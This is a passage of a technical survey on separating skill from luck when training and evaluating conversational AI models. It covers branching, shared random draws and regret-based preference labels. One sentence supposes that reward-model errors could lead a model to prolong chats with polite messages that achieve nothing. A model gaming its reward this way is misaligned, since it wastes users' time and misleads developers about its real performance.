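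The experiments used cooperative simulated users and replaced each sentence in their replies with an "inaudible" marker with probability 0.4. On a set of booking tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with STAGPO succeeded 76.8% of the time. Ordinary GRPO, starting from the untrained model, reached 72.0%. GRPO reached only 60.1% when the model had the same brief imitation training as in STAGPO and wrote the same descriptions, but the training did not group by them, so the grouping seems to have produced the gain. On τ²-bench, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with STAGPO scored only one point above the next-best method, a difference within the noise.

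Leaving the customer's tone out of the key does less harm here than in the earlier log of 1,000 conversations, where mixing patient and impatient users made asking the question look worse than answering immediately. A policy gradient uses the group's average only as a baseline, so a crude key removes less noise but does not reverse the result. The reversal would return if a developer used the group to decide which message was better and trained on that judgment.

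The written description is an exception because the baseline depends on its words. Adding the group comparison to the description's tokens can therefore bias the credit they receive, and STAGPO does this on the booking tasks.

### Branches at the user's reply

A developer can also hold the model's message fixed and change the user's reply. For two replies u and u′ to the same message m, the expected difference in outcome is

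V(h, m, u) − V(h, m, u′),

which is the difference between two luck terms. The model wrote the same words up to this point, so a pair of this kind gives no reason to credit or blame any of its turns before the branch. Its later turns respond to different replies, so the pair can't rank those either.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) uses such branches to find failures in customer-service agents. Its system, DIVERT, has a language model choose the user message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. DIVERT then generates three alternatives that keep the user's intent, picks the one least similar to the original and continues the conversation from there.

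The table compares twelve full conversations per task with eight full conversations and four branches, using GPT-OSS-120B as the agent. The figures are averages over three τ-bench domains.

| Method | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations only | 13.6 | 78 |
| Branches with ordinary replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| Branches with the most different replies | 16.2 | 81 |

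DIVERT finds more failures for the same amount of generated text, but its failure rate does not estimate how often ordinary users would meet a failure, because it is designed to find unusual replies. If replies were sampled in the ordinary way at a randomly chosen point, the average outcome would estimate Q(h, m), which is needed to separate skill from luck.

To restart a conversation with an agent that uses tools, DIVERT saves the database and the simulator's internal state along with the transcript. Gao and colleagues call restarting trivial for text, because the model only has to reread the transcript. But if an agent has already cancelled a flight, the second continuation must begin with that flight cancelled. Restoring the simulator's state also keeps its private persona. If the program drew a new persona from the whole population, a patient user might take over a conversation that an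 impatient user had begun.

*Not Every User Says It All* used both kinds of branch in one experiment. It selected 150 points in the booking dialogues where a masked sentence seemed to have hidden a detail the task required, and continued each dialogue four times under each of several changes. Restoring the user's original reply, a change to what the agent heard, raised the reward by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask the user once to repeat the message, a change to the model's own turn, raised it by 4.5 points. Making the agent ask whenever something was inaudible raised it by only 1.3 points, which is within the noise, so the effect of asking depended on when the agent asked.

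A later check found that 39 of the 150 conversation points were missing no required booking detail and that six more had partly wrong labels. On the remaining 105, restoring the reply gained 11.8 points, while asking once at the right time gained 3.0, about a quarter as much.

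## Giving compared conversations the same random draws

Branching leaves much of the noise, but a developer who runs the user simulator can remove more of it. If the simulator draws each user's temperament at random, it can use the same draw for both conversations in a pair. Simulation specialists call this common random numbers.

For two outcomes R and R′,

Var(R − R′) = Var(R) + Var(R′) − 2 × Cov(R, R′).

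The covariance is zero when the two conversations use separate draws. It is positive when shared draws make both go well or both go badly, and the variance of the difference then falls by twice the covariance. The average difference stays the same because each conversation taken alone has the same probabilities as before.

In the running example, a patient user raises the success rate of asking from 0.7 to 0.9 and that of answering from 0.5 to 0.8. An impatient user lowers them by the same amounts. Giving both conversations the same patience therefore produces a covariance of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 between their outcomes, which cuts the variance of the difference from 0.46 to 0.34. A developer then needs about 67 pairs instead of 90 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

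| Shared within each pair | "Ask" wins | "Answer" wins | Tie | Variance | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 90 |
| Patience | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 67 |
| Patience and all later luck | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 31 |

Among pairs with a winner, the share that favours the worse choice falls from 30% to 24%. In the last row, one random number between 0 and 1 decides both conversations, and each succeeds if the number is below its success rate, so asking never loses. No developer could arrange this with real text, but it gives the smallest variance that these success rates allow.

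Sharing draws can also increase the variance. Suppose half of the users like questions and half resent them, so that asking succeeds with 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, while answering succeeds with 20% and 80%. The average success rates are still 0.7 and 0.5, but a draw that helps one message now hurts the other, so sharing it raises the variance to 0.58 and the number of pairs needed to 114.

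Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the same warning about negative correlation, although pairing worked very well in the paper's own experiment. In a simulated economy of 100 households, a government learns a tax policy with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 pairs of runs with shared draws, the correlation between the two outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the confidence interval for the effect on output per person was a tenth as wide as with independent runs. If the correlation is ρ and the variances are similar, paired runs give the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs. In the running example, ρ is only 0.26, which gives a factor of 1.35.

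### Why the same seed is not enough

Programs take their random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence when it starts from the same number, called the seed. Starting two different conversations from one seed doesn't keep their draws aligned, because the generator produces its numbers in order, whatever the program uses them for. Nakash and colleagues used the seed 42 for the agent, the simulated user and the branching in all their experiments to make their runs repeatable.

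*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains the problem with a simulated epidemic. The first random number decides whether person 1 becomes infected. If so, the second sets the incubation time, and the third decides whether person 2 becomes infected. If a vaccine prevents person 1's infection, the program skips the incubation time and uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. This can change whether person 2 becomes infected, although nothing in the model connects the two people. Even a placebo could have this effect if the program used an extra number to check whether the placebo worked.

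Compared conversations get out of step almost at once. A language model that plays a user samples every token at random, so one extra word in a reply shifts which random number each later token gets. In one simulator that Suh and colleagues built, repeated messages also cause misalignment. When the simulator repeats its previous message, the program samples the reply again with slightly more randomness, which uses up more numbers. Each conversation still has the right probabilities, so the average difference remains correct, but once the two conversations have drifted apart, their later random draws no longer match in any useful way.

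Buffalo and colleagues propose to attach each random number to an event instead of a place in the sequence:

U = g(seed, event),

where g is a fixed function that scrambles its inputs into a number that looks random. Person 2's infection now gets the same number whether or not person 1 had an incubation time. In a support chat, the events might be "the user's temperament" and "the first attempt to restart the router".

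Someone still has to decide which events count as the same. In another example from Buffalo and colleagues, a patient has an appointment with one health worker in the first scenario and with a different one in the second. If the key identifies the appointment, the second scenario reuses the draw from the first. If it identifies the patient and the worker, the second scenario gets a new draw. Buffalo and colleagues regard this choice as a modelling assumption that no program can make automatically.

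Choosing a key for the random numbers is harder in conversation because the user's second message may answer a question in one conversation and react to a list of six fixes in the other. A key based on the message's position would use the same numbers for both, while a key that included the model's previous message would use new ones. Neither key biases the average. Reusing the numbers reduces noise only if they have similar effects in both conversations, and a number that selects a friendly word after one message may select a refusal after another.

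### What a simulated user can share

The easiest draws to share are those the program makes before the first message, such as the persona, the goal and the facts of the problem. A developer can also plan events in advance. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) runs each scenario with every model it tests. The simulated user has the same persona and hidden goal each time and pursues the same objectives at designated turns, but adapts its wording to the model's replies. The simulator is always Claude Sonnet 5 with the same instructions.

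How much a shared persona helps depends on how far success rates differ between personas, and the benefit is probably smaller than in the running example. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) reports a spread of 15.8 percentage points in goal achievement over 64,698 simulated conversations. If that is the gap between the easiest and hardest users, the variance between users is at most 0.158²/4, or about 0.006. A success-or-failure outcome with even odds has a variance of 0.25, so sharing the persona would remove at most 2.5% of the noise, compared with 26% in the running example. That figure would be higher for personas that differ more.

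Results also vary a lot by chance when the instructions are identical. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a test of models that simulate users, ran two GPT-6 models three times with the same persona, task, prompt and judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between repeats was 0.46 and 0.47 for chat tasks and between 0.63 and 0.75 for tasks on websites and in apps. Some of the disagreement came from the evaluated model and the judge, which also sampled new outputs each time.

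*UserProxyBench* found that the agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower on average when the simulated user strayed from its assigned goal. This was uncommon, but when two users are given the same goal, one may still stray from it by chance.

A developer could also share the random numbers that select each word of the user's replies. In the experiments on regenerating text with the same noise, this kept two texts similar only for a while. It should work best when the model's two messages differ only slightly, because the user's likely replies are then nearly the same. If one message asks a clarifying question and the other lists six fixes, even the first word of the user's reply has different probabilities, and sharing the random numbers may do little to keep the replies similar.

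### Shared luck in a training group

Group methods such as GRPO compare several attempts at the same task, so they can use the same random draws for every attempt. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tested this with an agent that uses software tools. The noise came from tool faults and grader errors rather than user replies, so the study is only indirect evidence about conversation.

Sakib calls the environment's random draws for an attempt its schedule, and defines the luck share as

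λ = Var(E[R | schedule]) / Var(R).

The numerator measures how much the average score varies between schedules, with each average taken over everything the agent might do under that schedule. The rest of the variance includes the effects of the agent's own choices and of their interaction with the schedule, such as when a fault ruins only the attempts in which the agent doesn't retry.

In the running example, if the user's patience is the schedule and the model asks half the time, patient users succeed 85% of the time and impatient ones 35%. The luck share is then 0.0625/0.24, or 26%. Under the earlier identity, luck made up 96% of the variance. That figure is higher mainly because it also included chance events after the user's first reply, which this schedule doesn't fix.

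The effect on reward differences follows in two steps. Once the schedule is fixed, two attempts are independent, because the agent makes its own random choices in each. Their only covariance therefore comes from the schedule, and it equals λ × Var(R). Substituting this into the formula for the variance of a difference gives

- 2 × Var(R) with separate schedules,
- 2 × (1 − λ) × Var(R) with a shared schedule.

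Sharing thus removes all the variance between schedules from the comparison. It also leaves the average policy-gradient update correct if each attempt's baseline is the average score of the other attempts, because that baseline satisfies the earlier rule for what a baseline may contain.

This works only if the model's own random draws are separate for each attempt. If two attempts by the same policy shared those draws too, they would be identical, with nothing to compare. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still bias the update, as in the earlier example with one user per group.

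### Better comparisons, noisier gradients

Training depends on the gradient, and a shared schedule can make the gradient noisier even while it makes reward differences more precise. Sakib proves this with a small problem in which an agent picks one of two actions with equal probability. One action succeeds and the other fails, but the grader marks a success as a failure with probability 0.1. Each group contains eight attempts.

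When the attempts share the grader's errors, the variance of reward differences falls by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient rises by a factor of 2.2, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. With separate errors, a group usually loses at most one or two of its successes, and the rest still move the gradient in the right direction. A shared error removes all of the group's successes, so every score is zero and the gradient vanishes. This happens in one group out of ten, while the gradient is at full strength in the other nine. The switching between the two accounts for about three quarters of the gradient's variance.

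Sakib also derives the exact condition under which sharing this kind of grader error reduces the total variance of the gradient:

E‖g‖² < (1/G²) × E[ Σᵢ rᵢ × ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖² ].

g is the group's gradient without grader errors, G is the number of attempts, and rᵢ is 1 if attempt i truly succeeded and 0 otherwise. Sᵢ is the direction that makes attempt i more probable, and S̄ is the average of these directions. The left side is large when the attempts agree on how to change the policy, and the right side is large when the successful attempts point in many different directions. In the two-action problem, sharing does harm because all successes push the same single parameter the same way, whereas a language model's attempts can differ in millions of parameters.

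A related result covers environmental luck more generally. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, compare an observed attempt with alternatives that replay its environmental noise step by step, even after the two have reached different situations. They prove that this reduces the variance of the gradient, compared with independent continuations, whenever

σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) × σ_inter,

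where m is the number of attempts. The first quantity, σ_luck, is the standard deviation of the average score from one draw to another. The second, σ_inter, measures how much the effect of an action changes with the draw.

Sakib's two-action problem is far below this threshold. A grader error matters only if the agent picked the right action, so luck and interaction are both 0.15. In the running example, if we leave out later luck and score each conversation by its success rate, luck is 0.25 and interaction is 0.05, because patience changes the success rates of both messages a lot but changes the gap between them less. This ratio of five guarantees an improvement for groups of up to twelve.

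Kim and colleagues tested the method on a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles. Agents trained with shared noise hit 3.3% of the obstacles, compared with 7.3% for agents trained with independent continuations, though the second figure varied enormously between training runs. The obstacles appear at random whatever the player does, so the same obstacle can appear in every alternative. A planned event in a conversation also happens whatever the model says, but a user's reply usually depends on what the model said. The theory also assumes that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. Kim and colleagues leave for future work hidden conditions that persist, as a bad mood would.

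### The registered experiment

Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle requests in a simulated back office, such as changing an address or refunding an order. In one condition, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary error, an outage or an out-of-date record. In the other, the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. The event keys contained the tool, the record and the number of times the agent had already made that call. They contained no free text, so the agent could not avoid a fault by rewording its request.

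For each condition, Sakib ran three pairs of training runs. In each pair, one run used shared schedules and the other used separate schedules. Sakib registered the criteria in September 2026, after one run had finished as a pilot. The main criterion required shared schedules to raise the success rate, averaged over training, by at least 3 points and to improve it in every pair.

| Effect of sharing | Tool faults | Grader errors |
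|---|---|---|
| Average success during training | +3.7 points | +0.3 points |
| Main criterion | Missed | Missed |
| Final success | +5.1 points | +1.4 points |
| Variance of the gradient | 40–63% lower | 21–30% lower |

With tool faults, the average improvement was large enough, but one of the three pairs showed a difference of −0.2 points, so the evidence for faster learning is suggestive at best. Final success was higher in all three pairs, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. With grader errors, repeating one run on a different type of processor changed its average success by 5 points, far more than the effect under study.

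The luck share under tool faults rose from between 0.33 and 0.38 at the start of training to between 0.44 and 0.53 at the end. These values partly reflect the test's design. The luck share was only 0.03 in the first version of the environment, before Sakib repaired several defects, added lasting outages and tied the faults to particular tools and records. Most environments not adjusted for this purpose may have less luck to remove.

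Sakib froze the model at eight points from two of the runs with tool faults and computed the gradient's variance with and without shared draws. Sharing lowered the variance at every point for both kinds of noise. It also lowered the variance of a second version of the gradient, closer to the one used in training, in 15 of 16 cases. Sakib gives no confidence intervals for these figures. One of the two runs belongs to the pair in which sharing did not improve average success, so a less noisy gradient did not reliably produce faster learning.

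One reason may be that sharing random draws produces more groups in which every attempt gets the same score, which leaves nothing to learn from. With tool faults, all eight attempts tied in more than half of the groups with shared schedules, compared with about 13% of those with separate ones. The extra ties in the running example have the same cause. A tie is often the correct result, because every attempt can fail under a hard schedule, but the developer still has to run all eight attempts.

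When all eight attempts in a group were correct, drawing the grader's errors separately for each attempt made their scores differ in 56% of groups, and GRPO then penalised a correct attempt. This never happened when the attempts shared the same errors.

A developer could run a small experiment to check whether the random draws that conversations could share in a user simulator explain enough variance to justify the effort of sharing them. Sakib estimated the share of variance due to luck by running eight schedules of tool faults with eight attempts each on 16 tasks. Repeating this with personas or planned events in place of tool faults would show how much variance they explain, but not whether sharing them speeds up learning.

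### Sharing the models' own randomness

Training requires separate draws for the model, but comparing two finished models does not. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) have several models answer the same prompt with the same random numbers at each token, using the Gumbel-max rule to turn those numbers into words. Here the rule is only a way of sampling, so it needs no assumption about real users.

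With shared draws, two models that give every token the same probabilities will write the same answer, so the comparison will correctly show no difference. With separate draws, one may be right and the other wrong by chance. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, shared draws reduced the number of samples needed to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to a given precision by 40%. The saving was up to 75% for models that were more alike. For very different models there was no saving, because their scores were not correlated.

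Longer answers give the models more chances to diverge. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, compared a small Qwen model with three later versions of itself on open-ended questions, with answers of up to 768 tokens. Sharing the draws token by token reduced the standard error to between 83% and 88% of its value with separate draws. Sharing whole answers reduced it further, to between 72% and 77%. In this method, the later model copies the original's answer with a probability that depends on how likely each model was to write it, and otherwise writes another. Each model still produces its answers with the same probabilities as it would with separate draws.

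A simulated conversation combines both difficulties, because the texts are long and the user's replies depend on what the models have already said.

### When shared draws change the winner

Shared draws never change the average difference in scores, but they can change how often one side wins. The average difference depends only on each side's own distribution of outcomes, while how often one side wins also depends on which outcomes occur together (the joint distribution).

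When only two models are compared and each conversation either succeeds or fails, this is mostly harmless. In the running example, the win rate for asking is 20 percentage points higher than its loss rate, whether or not the conversations use the same random draws.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that the order can change with three models. Their example has two prompts, and each model produces the better answer with the probability shown. The last two columns give each model's average win rate against the other two models.

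| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 16.2% | 3.0% |

With shared draws, Model A moves from last place to first. With separate draws, two models often differ by chance on the first prompt, where all three models' outcomes are uncertain, so most wins come from that prompt. Shared draws turn most of those wins into ties. Model A also has the highest average success rate, 70% compared with 69% and 69.5%, so the ranking with shared draws is better here. But the reversal comes from counting wins and ignoring losses. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods rank the models by their average success rate.

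Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a milder version of this on 500 questions people had asked chatbots, with GPT-4o as the judge. With separate draws, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it both ranked first. With shared draws, there were more ties, and only the original ranked first.

Counting ties as half a win doesn't solve the problem when outcomes can take more than two values. Suppose there are three equally common types of user. Message A leads to outcomes of 1, 2 and 3 for the three types, and message B to outcomes of 3, 1 and 2. Both average 2, and with separately drawn users each wins a third of the pairs. If both conversations get the same type of user, A wins two thirds of the pairs and B one third. Two thirds of users would do better with A by 1 each, but the other third would do worse by 2.

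Sharing draws affects any method that trains on preferences, because it changes the labels as well as their noise. In the running example, asking wins 70% of the decisive pairs with separate draws and 76% with shared patience. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those pairs would score asking higher by 0.85 in the first case and 1.17 in the second, although the messages haven't changed. If the conversations shared all their random draws, asking would never lose and the fitted gap would grow without limit. A developer who has a score for each conversation can avoid this by training on the score differences, which average 0.2 however many draws the conversations share.

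## Whether the people and models who judge conversations discount luck

All the corrections so far assume that a score or preference reflects how a conversation turned out. But a judge may instead have assessed whether the model chose well, and a label made that way already leaves out some of the luck. Subtracting luck from it only adds noise. In the running example, the correction would raise the score by 0.2 whenever the model asked an impatient user the question, even though the judge had never lowered the score for the user's impatience.

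### Results and decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes two ways in which people might compare attempts at a task. In the partial-return model, the judge adds up the rewards that each attempt collected, and the larger total tends to win. In the regret model, the judge adds up how far each choice fell short of the best one available, and the smaller total tends to win:

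regret = Σₜ [V*(hₜ) − Q*(hₜ, mₜ)].

Here V* and Q* are the expected outcomes if the best possible policy makes all later choices. They don't include the penalty from the derivation of DPO. Both models allow for noisy judges by setting the probability of preferring an attempt to σ of its lead, which one model measures in reward and the other in lower regret.

The best policy in the running example always asks, so the opening history is worth 0.7. An immediate answer has a regret of 0.2 and a question has none, however the conversation ends. The two models therefore disagree about a lucky answer and an unlucky question:

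| Conversation | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, patient, success | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask, impatient, failure | 0 | 0 |
| More likely to win | Answer (73%) | Ask (55%) |

A judge who compared regret without noise would prefer the question in every such pair, regardless of who the users were, but a judge who compares results prefers the answer in 15 pairs out of 100.

The paper also proves that noise-free preferences between results can leave the best choice undetermined. Suppose a safe action yields 0, while a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 or win some other amount. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. Someone who judges by results ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. Someone who judges by regret ranks both results of the gamble above the safe action if the win is 11, and below it if the win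 is 9. With unlimited data, preferences based on regret always identify the best policies.

However, the proof assumes that the judge knows how good each choice was. Regret also differs from the current policy's advantage because regret assumes ideal later turns. If a model uses the answers to its questions poorly, as in the earlier example of outdated labels, a judge who goes by regret will still prefer the question, even though asking it currently makes the model less successful.

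### People judging a delivery van

The same paper tested which model describes people better. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. Excluding people who misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

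They measured fit by the average negative log of the probability a model gave to each person's actual choice, so lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%, so regret fitted best but still left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people also tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more.

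Every move in this game had a fixed result, so no path was lucky or unlucky. Without randomness, the two models also make the same predictions about any two finished attempts from the same start, so the difference in fit must come from paths that stopped midway or began in different places. The experiment is good evidence that people look ahead to where a path leads, but it can't show whether someone comparing two finished support chats would blame the chat model for a customer's bad mood.

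### Steering people towards one kind of judgement

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) suspected that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, they tested this with the van game. They displayed each path's total reward or regret, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were which path had better immediate outcomes and which reflected better decision-making.

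| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Question | 9 | Significant | Not significant |
| Question, game with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

Displaying regret had a clear effect, but a developer who could calculate regret wouldn't need the judges. Training people to judge by regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation tired them. The comparison group's judgments also fitted the regret model fairly well already, which left less room for improvement.

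Only the last row involves luck. In that version, a van that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel chosen at random, so entering is a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. Asking about decision-making slightly improved the fit of the regret model but made the noise-free version of that model less accurate. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", shifted people's answers significantly towards the regret model, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had designed it to make people consider where the van ended up. With ten people per group, neither result is a sound basis for wording a question about conversations.

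The training would also need to change before anyone used it for conversations. It taught people a simpler formula, the rewards collected plus the improvement in the van's prospects, which matches regret only when nothing is random. For the two chats in the first table, this formula gives the lucky answer a score of 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 and the unlucky question a score of 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. It always ranks finished conversations with the same opening by their results, so it does not remove the effect of luck.

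### When a developer mistakes advantage for reward

Developers usually fit a reward model without knowing which kind of judgement produced the labels. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study the case where judges compared regret but the developer assumes they compared rewards. The score the model learns for each turn then approximates Q*(h, m) − V*(h), the turn's advantage under the best policy. The advantage is zero for the best message and negative for all others.

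Using the exact values as rewards does no harm. The best available score is zero after every history, so a policy can't gain by accepting a worse score now for a better one later, and choosing the highest-scoring message at each turn is optimal. A user's reply also can't change the best total still available, so under the best policy there is no luck to subtract.

Learned scores contain errors, and Knox and colleagues show that these errors matter when the best score after some history is not zero. If a useless move gets a slightly positive score, an agent may keep looping back to repeat it. A conversation never returns to an earlier history, but a similar error could reward a model for prolonging a chat with polite messages that achieve nothing.

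Knox and colleagues apply this to the fine-tuning of chat models such as ChatGPT, where each reply is usually optimized as if the conversation ended there. That approach may still suit conversations if raters accurately anticipated what would follow, because their labels would then measure advantages, which already include each reply's expected consequences.

### How results colour judgements of decisions

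In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported that people rated identical decisions lower after bad results than after good ones, a tendency known as outcome bias. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) repeated one of Baron and Hershey's questions with 2,058 Americans. Each person used a seven-point scale to rate a physician's decision to operate after reading that the operation had succeeded or failed. On average, people rated the decision more favourably after a success, and they did so again when asked a few weeks later. The successful operation had the higher stated risk, so someone who considered only the decision should have rated that choice lower.

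A judge who gives some weight to the result isn't necessarily making a mistake, because a failure is weak evidence that the choice was poor. Suppose a judge thinks asking is equally likely to have a success rate of 70% or 50%. The judge should then estimate the rate at 61.7% after one success and 57.5% after one failure, a difference of about four percentage points.

Giving results much more weight than that brings back the wrong labels. Suppose a judge knows the true success rates in the running example and scores each conversation by a weighted average of its opening message's success rate and its result. If the result's weight is below one sixth, the conversation that opens with the question scores higher in every pair. If the weight is above one sixth, the conversation that opens with the immediate answer scores higher in the 15 pairs in 100 where it succeeds and the other fails.

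### Language models as judges

Language models produce many of the labels in this field, but no published study appears to have asked a model to rate the same message after both a lucky and an unlucky outcome. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests model judges for many biases. The closest to a failure to discount luck is "fallacy oversight", in which the judge checks the final result and misses errors in the steps that led to it.

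Evidence on hindsight bias in models is mixed. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models everyday situations, revealed what happened next and asked how likely it had seemed beforehand. When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates than when they didn't know it. Removing that instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 for the Gemini version with more reasoning. A 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility found much larger hindsight effects in models than in people. The replication tested older models, and its task of assigning responsibility is more like judging a decision than Jhang's task of estimating a probability is.

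Models may also draw the wrong lesson from bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) showed 11 models a log in which one tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and another in 50–70%. A scripted agent had picked the better tool, which failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from this run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing a tool. The fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Lessons from lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect.

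One version of the writing instructions included directions to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, and a reminder that a single outcome does not prove a decision right or wrong. This reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The facts in the log mattered more. The lesson's effect was 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 when it did not. Without that statement, it was reasonable to suspect that the better tool had just broken. The six models most affected included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, while the Claude and GPT models showed little or no effect. Nakayashiki measured later choices rather than ratings, so these figures don't show how often a model judge would mislabel an unlucky conversation.

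Instructions can get a model to judge an agent's decisions, and not only the result, when it has rules to check them against. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into the records of a simulated support desk without changing the agent's final reply. In some, the agent refunded the right amount but skipped the required eligibility check, which is a bad decision with a good result. A 14-billion-parameter model that was told to check each step flagged all of these hidden faults and none of the 100 clean records. When it saw the same steps but had to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean records fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. However, deciding whether to ask a customer a question has no written procedure like the support desk's.

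### Asking what was reasonable at the time

The obvious remedy is to tell judges to rate each message by what the model knew when it wrote it. This should stop them from crediting or blaming the model because a user thanked it warmly or closed the window, but they must also disregard what later replies revealed. In the earlier example where half of the users resent questions, asking is still the better choice on average. A judge who learns from an angry reply that this user resents questions, and then decides that the model should have answered at once, is using knowledge the model didn't have. Such a judge would call the better message a mistake in half of all conversations.

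Hiding the rest of the conversation from a judge is more reliable than asking the judge to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models could query a copy of themselves that had not seen the unwanted information, and they mostly accepted the copy's answer. The tests concerned gender and race rather than outcomes. For a conversation, a developer can end the transcript at the message being judged, but the judge then loses the evidence that the ending provides, which is the reason for letting raters see it.

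Either way, the judge must forecast how the conversation would usually go, which means estimating Q(h, m) without any data. Errors in these forecasts are more dangerous than luck because they tend to repeat. If a judge expects asking to succeed 45% of the time when the true rate is 70%, every label will favour the immediate answer, and collecting more labels will only make the mistake look more certain. Labels based on results are wrong in 30% of the decisive pairs, but in the running example their average still favours asking.

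A judge's forecasts can be good enough for training. When Shani and colleagues had a judge predict which of two teaching messages would lead to a better lesson, the resulting model did about as well as one trained on labels from completed lessons. Clarifying questions may be harder to judge, since Zhang, Knox and Choi improved their models by replacing ordinary labels with ones that took the user's answer into account. A developer can test for such misjudgments by asking the judge for a probability of success instead of a verdict. When the judge gives messages a 70% chance, about 70% of those conversations should succeed. If the rate were higher or lower for one type of message, that would show a bias that can't be detected from a single conversation.

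## Learning from real users, whose conversations cannot be rerun

With real users, a developer can't use branching or shared draws, because each person replies to a given message only once. Developers can still randomise the messages that users receive, estimate values from large batches of real conversations, or train against a simulator instead.

### Randomising a message in a live conversation

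Fresh and Shin suggest moving the randomisation inside the conversation. At a chosen turn, the researcher looks at the history and draws the next message from a distribution set by the design. A language model already samples its messages, but almost no exact wording recurs, so randomising between kinds of message is more practical. A program could choose at random, with set probabilities, whether to instruct the model to ask a question or answer at once, and record the probabilities. The experiment then measures the effect of the instruction, averaged over the wordings the model produces in response.

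The probability may depend on the history, provided the program records it. In the earlier log of 1,000 conversations, asking looked worse than answering because the model mostly questioned impatient users. Suppose the program had recorded its probabilities. The analyst can then weight each conversation by 0.5 divided by the probability of the message that the user received:

| User | First model turn | Probability | Weight | Conversations, weighted | Successes, weighted |
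|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Ask | 0.2 | 2.5 | 100 → 250 | 90 → 225 |
| Patient | Answer | 0.8 | 0.625 | 400 → 250 | 320 → 200 |
| Impatient | Ask | 0.8 | 0.625 | 400 → 250 | 200 → 125 |
| Impatient | Answer | 0.2 | 2.5 | 100 → 250 | 20 → 50 |

After weighting, asking succeeds in 350 of 500 conversations and answering in 250 of 500, which gives the correct effect of 0.2. The calculation uses only the recorded probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to judge anyone's temperament. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that such a weight makes the data look as if the program had randomised with a different probability, which in this case is one half.

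Rare messages get large weights, which adds noise. The standard error of this estimate is about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 if the program had tossed a fair coin for everyone, so the uneven split requires 40% more conversations for the same precision. If the model never asked patient users anything, weighting could not show how asking affects them.

The noise gets much worse when an analyst evaluates a whole new policy this way, because the weights multiply from turn to turn. Suppose the logged model chose between two kinds of message with equal probability at each of ten turns, and the new policy always chooses the first kind. Only one logged conversation in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout, and it gets a weight of 1,024. Syrgkanis and Zhan (2023) discuss this problem, usually called the curse of horizon, in *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference*. Estimating the effect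 of one turn avoids the problem if the logged policy makes all the later choices, because then only that turn needs a weight.

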